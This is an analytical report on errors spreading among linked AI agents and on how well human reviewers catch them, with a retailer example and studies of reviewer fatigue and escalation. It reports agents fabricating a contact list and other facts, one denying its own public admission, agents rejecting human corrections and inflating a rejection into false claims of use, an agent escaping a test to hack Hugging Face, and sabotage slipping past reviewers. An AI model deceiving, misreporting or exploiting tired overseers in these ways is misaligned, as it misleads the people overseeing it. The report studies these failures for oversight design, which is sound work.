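Agents can also start with different conclusions and then settle on a wrong one. This is false consensus when they treat their agreement as evidence. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes an experiment in which researchers put agents into group discussions where other agents gave persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts. The agents later repeated the false claims as things they remembered.

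Kozobarich, who followed the AI Village as an outside observer, also saw a group abandon a correct conclusion. The agents were playing a game in which some of them were secretly saboteurs. One, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, announced in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied saying so. Another agent cited the message and its timestamp, but Sonnet kept denying it. Some agents could not find the message, and the one that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information. By the end of the day, the group had given Sonnet's confident denial more weight than the log.

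Even when agents agree on the right answer, they may all be relying on the same piece of evidence. In a test that Kozobarich cites, two agents correctly rejected a suspicious request, and each took the other's judgement as confirmation. Both had relied on the same sign of the sender's identity, which an attacker might have faked.

The retailer's managers face a similar problem with the weekly summary. The five matching records behind it all come from a single reading of one bar chart, so their agreement doesn't confirm the number. Before counting the records as separate sources, a manager needs to know where each number came from.

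### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village's search for an invented contact list shows how a shared record can make a false claim persist. According to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which organised the project, the four agents had chosen in mid-2025 to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They worked for two hours a day, each with its own computer, and visitors could join their group chat. Two agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, one on OpenAI's o3 and one on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

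Besides the list, o3 made up a budget and a phone during the project. When o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. The name suggested that somebody had exported 93 real contacts, which may be why the agents treated the file as proof.

The agents ignored people's corrections and kept searching for four days. During that time, Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, but its version contained only the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venue contacts, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets. The list now existed as a file with some real addresses, so it looked more credible than when o3 first mentioned it.

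The agents eventually accepted that there had never been a list, though the organisers do not explain what changed. The organisers ended another fruitless search in the same project more easily. The agents had spent weeks looking for a venue, and when the organisers asked them to stop and pick a park, o3 chose one immediately. This is only one comparison, but an instruction to stop may work better than a factual correction, because an agent can follow it without revising what it has recorded.

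AI Digest says this happened because the other agents tended to believe o3's claims without checking them and write them into memory. Each agent in the Village receives its memory file at the start of every session, so a false claim recorded there returns the next day even if nobody repeats it. The same thing happened when the agents thought they had lost some sign-up responses. In a message quoted in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, staff told them that one agent had probably hallucinated this "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

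The agents ran on models from three companies, but they still searched for the list without asking whether anyone had ever compiled it. Using different models can help when one of them checks a claim independently.

In another episode, which Kozobarich describes, agents spent a day searching for a document that they had hallucinated. When people told them it did not exist, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting. Their logs proved only that they had searched. One agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the group had chosen "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". To correct such a group, a person therefore has to post the truth in the chat, remove the misleading file, and correct every memory that mentions it.

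A recorded error can also grow as agents rewrite it. The Village agents built a web tool to check who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the rejection as a sign that the tool was useful and repeated that claim in later messages. They eventually told people outside the Village that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

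### The outages of November 2026

Over six days in November 2026, a run of large outages led many people to suspect that AI had caused failures across several organisations at once. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, lists nine of them and the explanations available by 18 November:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other services | Two software bugs, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
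| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic communications | A flood of connection attempts, possibly triggered by a new router |
| 13 November | Workday | Payroll and timekeeping | A backup site wrote to live databases |
| 13 November | Anthropic | Claude services | No details |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots' applications | A technology problem, with no further details |
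| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transfers | A software bug |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Internal classified network | A patch for flaws in PHP, a programming language |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Customer sign-in | No details |

The details about Microsoft's bugs and capacity come from news reports. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Microsoft's email service was down for nearly a day, affecting 450 million users, and that the FAA's failure led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. Officials ruled out a cyberattack.

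The argument that AI is to blame is indirect. AI models have found thousands of software flaws that attackers could exploit, so companies are rushing to install patches, and a rushed patch can break something else. The rush is well documented. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Bank of America disclosure that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

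Whether this rush caused the outages is much less certain. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. The *Washington Sun* reported that the banks' chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same. Tangermann (2026) relayed that report under the headline *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, which overstated it, because the *Sun*'s sources blamed updates meant to protect against AI-equipped attackers. Hochstein found explicit reporting of a security patch for only one of the nine incidents, the NSA outage.

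Even the NSA's outage may not have involved AI. On 18 November, nobody outside the agency knew whether AI or a person had found the flaws in PHP (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). Two days later, administration officials insisted that the NSA's problems were not connected to the other outages (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

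The nine outages were not one cascade. Nobody has identified a route from one to another, and repairing Microsoft's email on Thursday would not have prevented the FAA's network outage on Friday. Some outages did spread internally, including Microsoft's, where servers became overloaded during recovery. JPMorgan's bug also delayed transactions with other banks.

A few of these incidents may share a cause. Rushed patching fits the NSA's outage, may fit the banks', and could fit Apple's if the internal update contained security fixes. It does not explain well the failure at Workday, the one involving the FAA's router, or one of Microsoft's two bugs, which was already three months old.

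Coincidence probably explains most of the cluster. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a site where users report problems, received nearly 6 million complaints in the United States in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But the previous 30 days had only three major outages, fewer than the typical five. Journalists may also have covered problems such as Marriott's that they would have ignored in a quieter week. Detailed incident reports could change this assessment if they show that several organisations had just installed urgent security fixes.

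Agents did not pass errors to one another in any of these accounts. Even in the version in which AI is to blame, it mainly found flaws, and people were responsible for the fixes. The outages are still relevant to oversight because the people approving patches had much the same difficulty as someone approving an agent's order. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the approver "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

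### Cascades on a global scale

The clearest examples of cascades among language-model agents involve only a few agents, in experiments or in the AI Village. None of the incidents above was a cascade among agents at many organisations. This is only weak evidence that such cascades are unlikely, because agents at different companies had few deliberate links in mid-2026. Sudden crashes in automated trading suggest that interacting programs can fail on a large scale, but trading programs have far more direct connections than most companies' agents today.

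An AI agent can already harm companies other than the one running it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*).

Predictions of worldwide cascades are based mainly on what might happen as agents gain more links and more authority. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under one organisation, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments such as the public internet, where no central authority governs the agents. They expect failures across whole populations of agents in open environments, and they discuss the possibility of agents copying themselves or taking over shared infrastructure. These possibilities are reasons to prepare,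 but nobody can yet estimate from past cases how often they would happen.

Common-cause failures need no links between agents, so they could become widespread sooner than cascades. Anthropic's outage on 13 November affected the service that other companies' software uses to access Claude. Agents that depended on it could have failed together. Each company would have seen error messages, however, so the outage would have been easier to notice than an error of judgement shared by the agents.

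Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by twenty firms. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with roughly 0.3% if each firm had ranked them at random. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap. But no firm could have seen the pattern in its own records, because each had rejected three-quarters of its applicants, as planned.

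## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

People who review an agent's work usually notice when something visibly fails, such as a test or a payment. They often miss silent defects, which are errors that trigger no failed test or warning. The retailer's order for 105,000 units is one, because the forecast, order and invoice all agree. Most evidence on how well people find such errors comes from experiments with a single agent, many of them in programming, where researchers can check whether the work was right.

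### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python programs with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct for one task, visibly wrong for another and silently wrong for the third. The visibly wrong code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. The silently wrong code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants' code had to pass the check before they could hand it in, and the instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

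One program, for example, had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. A participant could catch this error by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate was 27.8% in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had done. This feedback may have helped, but so may practice, and the experiment had no group without feedback to separate the two effects. Participants fixed the refund error 75% of the time but fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes only 8% of the time, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

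Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on the silently wrong tasks barely changed after participants saw their first-round results, going from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher on the task where they caught the defect. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

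Beginner programmers resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a company should probably choose reviewers who know the work, even if they have rarely used an agent.

### Where the reviews went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each participant did before handing in a silently wrong program:

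| How the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but an unrelated one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after checking a relevant requirement | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

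Few people skipped the review, but in 29 of the 43 misses the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. Many reran an example that already worked or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. This looks like diligent reviewing from outside, and would also look that way in a log of the number of tests or messages. At the retailer, comparing an order with the forecast would be a similarly general check.

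Participants made additional checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of cases), but the later checks seem to have been better. The share that addressed a relevant requirement rose from 50% to 63%, although this increase could be due to chance. Participants improved more clearly at understanding the results. When they had produced evidence of the defect, they recognised the defect in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

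### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

Reviewers may be more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a silently wrong task came straight after a visibly wrong one, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects (50%). With one correct task in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9.1%). Perhaps a single success restored their trust. In an interview before the experiment, one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

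This result is only suggestive because the 11 cases came from six people and different tasks appeared in different positions, although the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before (39%) or after (40%) the visible failure.

Explicit warnings do not guarantee careful review. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent inserted. When a monitor warned them about it, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

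### Giving reviewers a better account of the work

Reviewers might do better if they could more easily see what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and produces a step-by-step account with screenshots.

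In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could intervene. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Many participants found the agent's account long and repetitive, and several focused on the final result.

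The second study compared three shorter presentations of an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its steps, a written explanation linked to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the checklist. Each presentation was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This suggests a weakness of flowcharts, since a plan can be sensible even if the agent carries out one of its steps badly.

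For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full account and linked each item to the relevant screenshots. They compared this with the ordinary account, using 12 new participants:

| Measure | Ordinary account | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

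With so few participants, all three differences are uncertain. The small gain in accuracy is even less encouraging than it looks, because the reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface and that the whole gain came from two correct answers they rejected with the ordinary account.

The misplaced confidence may have arisen because the checklist relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer still saw a green tick. A similar checklist at the retailer could show a tick beside "order matches forecast", which would be true but still mislead the approver.

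*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 developers. Most never actively followed an agent's reasoning while it worked, and many assumed it had done what its plan described. Some felt they had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

### Older findings about people and automation

Researchers had documented most of these problems long before anyone supervised a language model.

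Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but still rated only 46% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82% when it was right.

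Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for an occasional signal, declines with time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. An employee who watches a dashboard of AI agents all afternoon has a similar job but must read more.

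People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in a simplified version of airport baggage screening. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. This suggests that the experiments on agents overstate how well reviewers would do at work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, two-thirds of the agent's first versions were wrong. If only one in a thousand of the retailer's orders is wrong, an approver will see almost nothing but good orders for months.

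In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". Automation leaves people to handle the cases the machine cannot, while taking away the practice and awareness they need to do so. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this in 1995 with a navigation task in which people relied on an expert system. When the system failed, people who had understood the situation less well while it was working took longer to make decisions themselves.

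Some evidence suggests that people also lose skill after they start working with AI. A 2025 study of Polish endoscopists compared colonoscopies they performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

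Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than a person can examine and repeatedly asks for permission to continue, so people start approving its requests without reading them. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, which makes them less able to judge it. Because the agent rarely needs correcting, they have little reason to stay alert.

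Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains on them, later agents may learn to produce whatever tired reviewers accept, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. This would make reviewers even less careful. The loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and does not show that it has happened.

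Some of the proposed remedies are changes to the software, which could prompt reviewers to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to say what evidence would change their minds. It could also group related actions and automatically check properties that need no judgement. Other remedies are up to the organisation using the agents, which can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and keep anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. The organisation can also watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

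Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but point out that using an explanation well requires the very abilities that are declining, and that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports their caution, since its interface helped people work faster without catching more wrong answers.

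The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that training on people's preferences cannot be trusted to produce such systems if the raters are inattentive.

The paper runs no experiments, and much of the research it cites is about people using AI for their own tasks rather than reviewing agents as a job. Dissanayake and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Participants caught more silent defects in the second round, so reviewing does not have to make people worse, at least over one session with feedback. But people who often delegated work to agents were no better at finding defects than people who rarely did, which is a reason to doubt that people will learn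 this skill through ordinary use. Neither result shows what happens after a year of approving orders. Until someone measures that, the retailer would be sensible to have its buyers forecast a few products themselves each month, which would take little time and keep them familiar with normal demand.

### People overseeing several agents

A limited search in late 2026 found no controlled experiment measuring how many errors people catch when they oversee a network of agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents one expert can reliably oversee, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for validated ways to measure oversight in multi-agent settings.

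The closest case is an observational study, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), of one scientist who directed a lead agent and several specialist agents at an X-ray facility. The specialists ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The researchers used message logs from three sessions, totalling more than 50 hours, to reconstruct who introduced, noticed and fixed each error.

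The scientist caught 18%, 8% and 18% of the corrected errors in the three sessions, and the agents caught most of the others. These figures don't measure how many errors the scientist missed, because they include only corrected errors. Language models did most of the labelling, though people and other models checked samples.

The scientist still made a distinctive contribution, often finding problems by looking at plots of the results, while agents tended to find them in code and logs. In one case, the lead agent had checked a setting and confirmed that the instrument could move in steps as small as 0.01 mm. The scientist noticed that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent then found that the setting had no effect.

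Other studies with several agents did not measure whether people caught mistakes. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a dashboard for supervising coding agents that worked in parallel. The developers completed 63% more tasks per minute, but did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tasks excluded code review. In *DiLLS* (2026), 12 developers used a tool that summarised the records of failed multi-agent runs. Their average confidence in their diagnoses rose from 3.42 to 4.50, but the researchers had no correct answers to check the diagnoses against. Given how confident people were when they missed silent defects, that increase is weak evidence that the tool worked.

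### Sorting failures by what a person can see

Without direct measurements, a company can at least ask what a person would need to know to notice each kind of failure. Four kinds are particularly relevant to linked agents:

| Failure | What a person needs to notice it | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong purpose | Knowledge of what the work is for | Agents restock a product that the retailer plans to drop |
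| Implausible quantity | A sense of what is normal | An order is ten times the usual size |
| Plausible false premise | The original source | A forecast is 15% too high because an agent used an old report |
| Pattern across many agents | Records from all of them | Every forecast is slightly too high, so the warehouse slowly fills |

People should be relatively good at noticing when agents are pursuing the wrong goal, since they know what they wanted. The scientist at the X-ray facility, for example, noticed that the agents had drifted towards measuring the wrong structure. But to notice this, reviewers have to see the goal the agents are pursuing. In 10 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error began with a faulty initial handoff, mostly because a managing agent had garbled the task or replaced it with a different one. A person who saw only the final answer might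 have had trouble telling that it answered a different question.

Reviewers who know the normal range easily notice an implausible quantity, unless something seems to explain it. A plausible false premise is much harder to notice because nothing in the output looks odd. For example, half the participants missed the invented youth price in the aquarium task.

A false premise can also become more convincing as agents pass it along. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a chain of four agents in which the first gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates a rise of 8.3% from this figure, and the third attributes the rise to supply problems. The fourth, which has no source documents and can check only whether the report is consistent, approves it as well reasoned. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o's detection rate for false claims fell from 72.0% at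 the first stage to 50.9% at the fourth. Whether people show the same decline is unknown, but a human reviewer with only the finished report would also lack the source documents.

Even a careful reviewer cannot see a pattern across many agents by reviewing one action at a time. The simulated firms in Kim and colleagues' hiring study had this problem. Finding such a pattern requires an auditor with access to combined records.

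Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge which controls could have seen and reached each error. It rated human review as able to do so in 33% of the runs, compared with 74% for an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents had ignored. No people took part in the runs, so both figures are rough estimates rather than measured detection rates.

### The order for 105,000 units

A buyer who knows that the product sells about 10,500 units should immediately notice that the quantity in the retailer's wrong order is implausible. But most of the people who could review the order know less than that buyer, or see the number in a context that makes it look more plausible.

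To someone who approves orders for hundreds of products and sees a matching forecast, the error now looks like a plausible tenfold rise in demand. The supplier's staff and the retailer's payments clerk would have only the same records as their agents. The managers see the claim about demand in their summary, and it should surprise them, but the other records all seem to support it.

Adding approvers would help less than the retailer might expect. Suppose three people review the order, the payment and the truck booking, and each has a 60% chance of missing the error, about the miss rate for silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the error 22% of the time. But they all see the same wrong quantity and none sees the bar chart, so they are likely to make the same mistake, as agents with a shared blind spot do.

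It would probably help more to ask a buyer to write down the quantity they expect before seeing the order, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for decisions in general. A buyer who had written 11,000 would then have to explain the difference. This works only because the error is so large. If the forecasting agent had misread "10.5K" as "12.5K", the order would be 19% too high, which a buyer might easily attribute to a good season. Somebody would have to read the chart in the sales report to catch that error.

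## Deciding which actions a person should review

The retailer's seven agents take 280 consequential actions an hour, far more than one person can examine properly. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who caught a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task. At that pace, a reviewer working without breaks would get through 5.6 actions an hour, or 2% of the total, so someone has to decide which actions the reviewer sees.

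### How much one reviewer can cover

The 10.8 minutes covers the whole task, so checking an order may be quicker. But even much faster reviews would leave most actions unexamined:

| Minutes per review | Reviews per hour | Share of the 280 actions | Reviewers needed to cover everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 (defect caught) | 5.6 | 2% | 51 |
| 5.8 (defect missed) | 10.3 | 4% | 28 |
| 2 | 30 | 11% | 10 |
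| 0.2 (13 seconds) | 280 | 100% | 1 |

Someone who is reading closely can look idle in an activity log, so a manager who wants faster reviews should be careful about how to measure effort. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time on the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

If the 2% were chosen at random, most bad actions would go unreviewed. Each bad action would have a 2% chance of being in the sample, so 35 would have to occur for an even chance that the sample includes at least one. If the reviewer notices only 39% of the bad actions they examine, as in the coding study, about 90 would have to occur for an even chance of catching one.

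A cascade gives the reviewer a few more chances to catch an error. The wrong forecast of 105,000 units leads to about ten consequential actions, counting the forecast itself. A random sample would include at least one of them 18% of the time, but that one might be the truck booking, by which time the retailer has already paid.

Reid and colleagues list oversight saturation, in which agents act faster than reviewers can examine their actions, as a failure of multi-agent systems. If the retailer's agents kept working while one person checked every action afterwards, about 2,200 actions would be unexamined after one eight-hour day, and checking them would take that person another 49 such days. Saturation can be hard to notice because a reviewer can keep the queue short by approving actions without reading them.

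### A model of a reviewer who tires

Sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, demonstrates this with a simulated reviewer who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. Up to *C* reviews, the reviewer is perfect. Each further review lowers reliability by 2 percentage points until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

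Turan applied this formula to 125 actions, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and labelled 42 safe and 83 dangerous. An automatic guard, which combined fixed rules with a language model, gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. A dangerous action could therefore run if the guard scored it too low or a tired reviewer approved it.

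| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even the safest setting overloaded the reviewer, because it escalated 64% of actions and required 80 reviews when the capacity was 25. The guard detected dangerous actions so poorly that escalating fewer actions would have let more of the dangerous ones run automatically.

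No people took part. The reviewer's fatigue is simulated, and the finding that escalating everything is worse depends on the assumed decline. The simulated reviewer never recovers by taking a break. The labels are one author's judgements. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in three different roles, it labelled 45 of them safe in the "cautious" role and 87 in the "pragmatic" one. The percentages come from a deliberately difficult set in which two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, so the retailer should not adopt 64% or 72% as a target.

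The order of reviews also matters in this model. If the reviewer with a capacity of 25 saw all the dangerous actions before the safe ones, the formula implies that about 37% of the dangerous actions would get through even with everything escalated, compared with 42% at the best threshold. No real guard could order the actions perfectly, but the calculation is a reason to review the riskiest ones first.

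By this formula, how long a reviewer at the retailer stays reliable depends heavily on the pace of reviews. Someone with a capacity of 25 who had to approve all 280 actions an hour would use it up in about five minutes, and their reliability would reach its minimum after 14 minutes. At 10.8 minutes per review, an eight-hour shift contains 44 reviews, so someone with a capacity of 50 would stay reliable throughout.

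### Sorting actions by risk

A better approach than random selection is to send a person the actions that would do the most harm if they were wrong. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the need for monitoring on an action's stakes, its reversibility, and what the agent's tools and memory allow it to do. In a system of linked agents, it also helps to consider how far the action's effects can travel and how unusual it is. The retailer could proceed as follows:

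1. List the kinds of action each agent takes and count how many it takes in an hour.
2. Work out whether the company can undo each kind, and until when. Partnership on AI classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible.
3. Use the map of links to count the agents that will rely on the action, directly or through other agents. This is its reach.
4. Choose a test of novelty that does not depend on another agent's output, such as comparing a quantity with last year's sales.
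5. Set a value above which an action always goes to a person.
6. Below that value, send a person any action that is unusual and also either hard to undo or far-reaching. Let the rest run, but review a random sample of them.
7. Run these rules on a month of past records to see how many actions an hour they would escalate, and adjust them until the reviewers have enough time.

The number of reviews stays low mainly because an action must also be novel to need one. If the retailer reviewed every irreversible action, the 40 payments an hour would occupy more than seven people. Reviewing every far-reaching action would add another 40 forecasts.

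For the retailer's own agents, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Agents that rely on it | When a person reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Yes, until another agent uses it | 6 | More than three times last year's sales |
| Stock target | Yes, though reserved space may cost money | 5 | More than three times last year's target |
| Order | Until the supplier ships, perhaps for a fee | 4 | More than three times last year's sales, or over $50,000 |
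| Payment | Rarely | 1 | New bank account, or over $50,000 |
| Managers' summary | Yes, by sending a correction | 0 | Only in the random sample |

The supplier's and carrier's 80 actions an hour are missing because the retailer has no authority to hold them.

Suppose the rules escalate one forecast, one order and one payment in a typical hour, and the reviewer adds one action chosen at random. Four reviews take 43 minutes, which leaves 17 minutes for breaks and difficult cases. The reviewer needs this slack because actions arrive at irregular intervals. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and widely varying review times, an action would wait an average of 28 minutes for review. At five reviews an hour, the average wait would be 97 minutes, and at 5.6 the queue would grow without limit.

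These rules would hold the forecast of 105,000 units before the planning agent could use it, so none of the later actions would happen. They would not catch the smaller misreading, a forecast of 12,500 units. Only the random sample could include it, and that sample covers about one in 200 of the actions that no rule escalates.

The random sample is more useful for finding out whether the rules miss many bad actions. After 20 working days, the reviewer would have checked 160 randomly chosen actions. If the reviewer found no bad actions among them, the retailer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.9% of the actions outside the rules were bad. But that could still mean almost four bad actions an hour, and the calculation assumes the reviewer would have recognised any bad action in the sample.

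### Using the agent's own confidence

Another method is to have the agent state how confident it is and send a person the cases below a threshold. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. They chose each system's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Each system and its reviewers together had to reach 76% reliability, with a statistical margin for chance.

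GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help (72.8% and 72.5%), but GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference to Sonnet 5's stated confidence, which better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

The available thresholds may explain some of the gap. Systems tend to repeat the same few confidence values, so a small change in the threshold can send many more cases to a person. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate on the first half of the cases. Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were correct, yet 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. The nearest threshold available for Qwen made it more reliable than the target required.

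Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would resolve 90% of the cases correctly, but no people reviewed them. To meet the target, reviewers would have to be right at least 80.5% of the time at GPT-5.4's threshold and at least 67.7% at Sonnet 5's. The 39% from the coding study was for a different task, but it suggests that a company should measure its reviewers' success before relying on such a threshold.

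Both review rates would be expensive for the retailer, which would need 11 people to review 29.6% of its 200 actions an hour and 15 to review 39.2%. Confidence would also be a poor guide to the error in the forecast, because the planning and purchasing agents cannot check the number and could pass it on with high confidence. Low confidence is a good reason to escalate an action, but high confidence should not exempt an action that the other rules would send to a person.

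### How deployed systems use reviewers

*Measuring Agents in Production* reports that 68% of systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and puts reliance on human evaluation at 74%. These survey figures are less conclusive than they look. Only 86 of the 306 practitioners described systems in production or pilot use. Sixty of them answered the question about steps, and 47% reported fewer than five.

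Only 31 teams answered the question about evaluation, and they could choose several methods. Of these, 74% used human evaluation, including during development, and many of those teams also used other methods. Language models acted as judges in 52% of the systems. The data are from April to November 2025, and practice may have changed since.

If each step were one consequential action, a ten-step limit would require 28 human interventions an hour at the retailer. At 10.8 minutes per intervention, this would take five reviewers, and a five-step limit would take about ten. The limits were probably more manageable for the surveyed companies because most of their agents worked directly for a person, who could check the result as part of the job.

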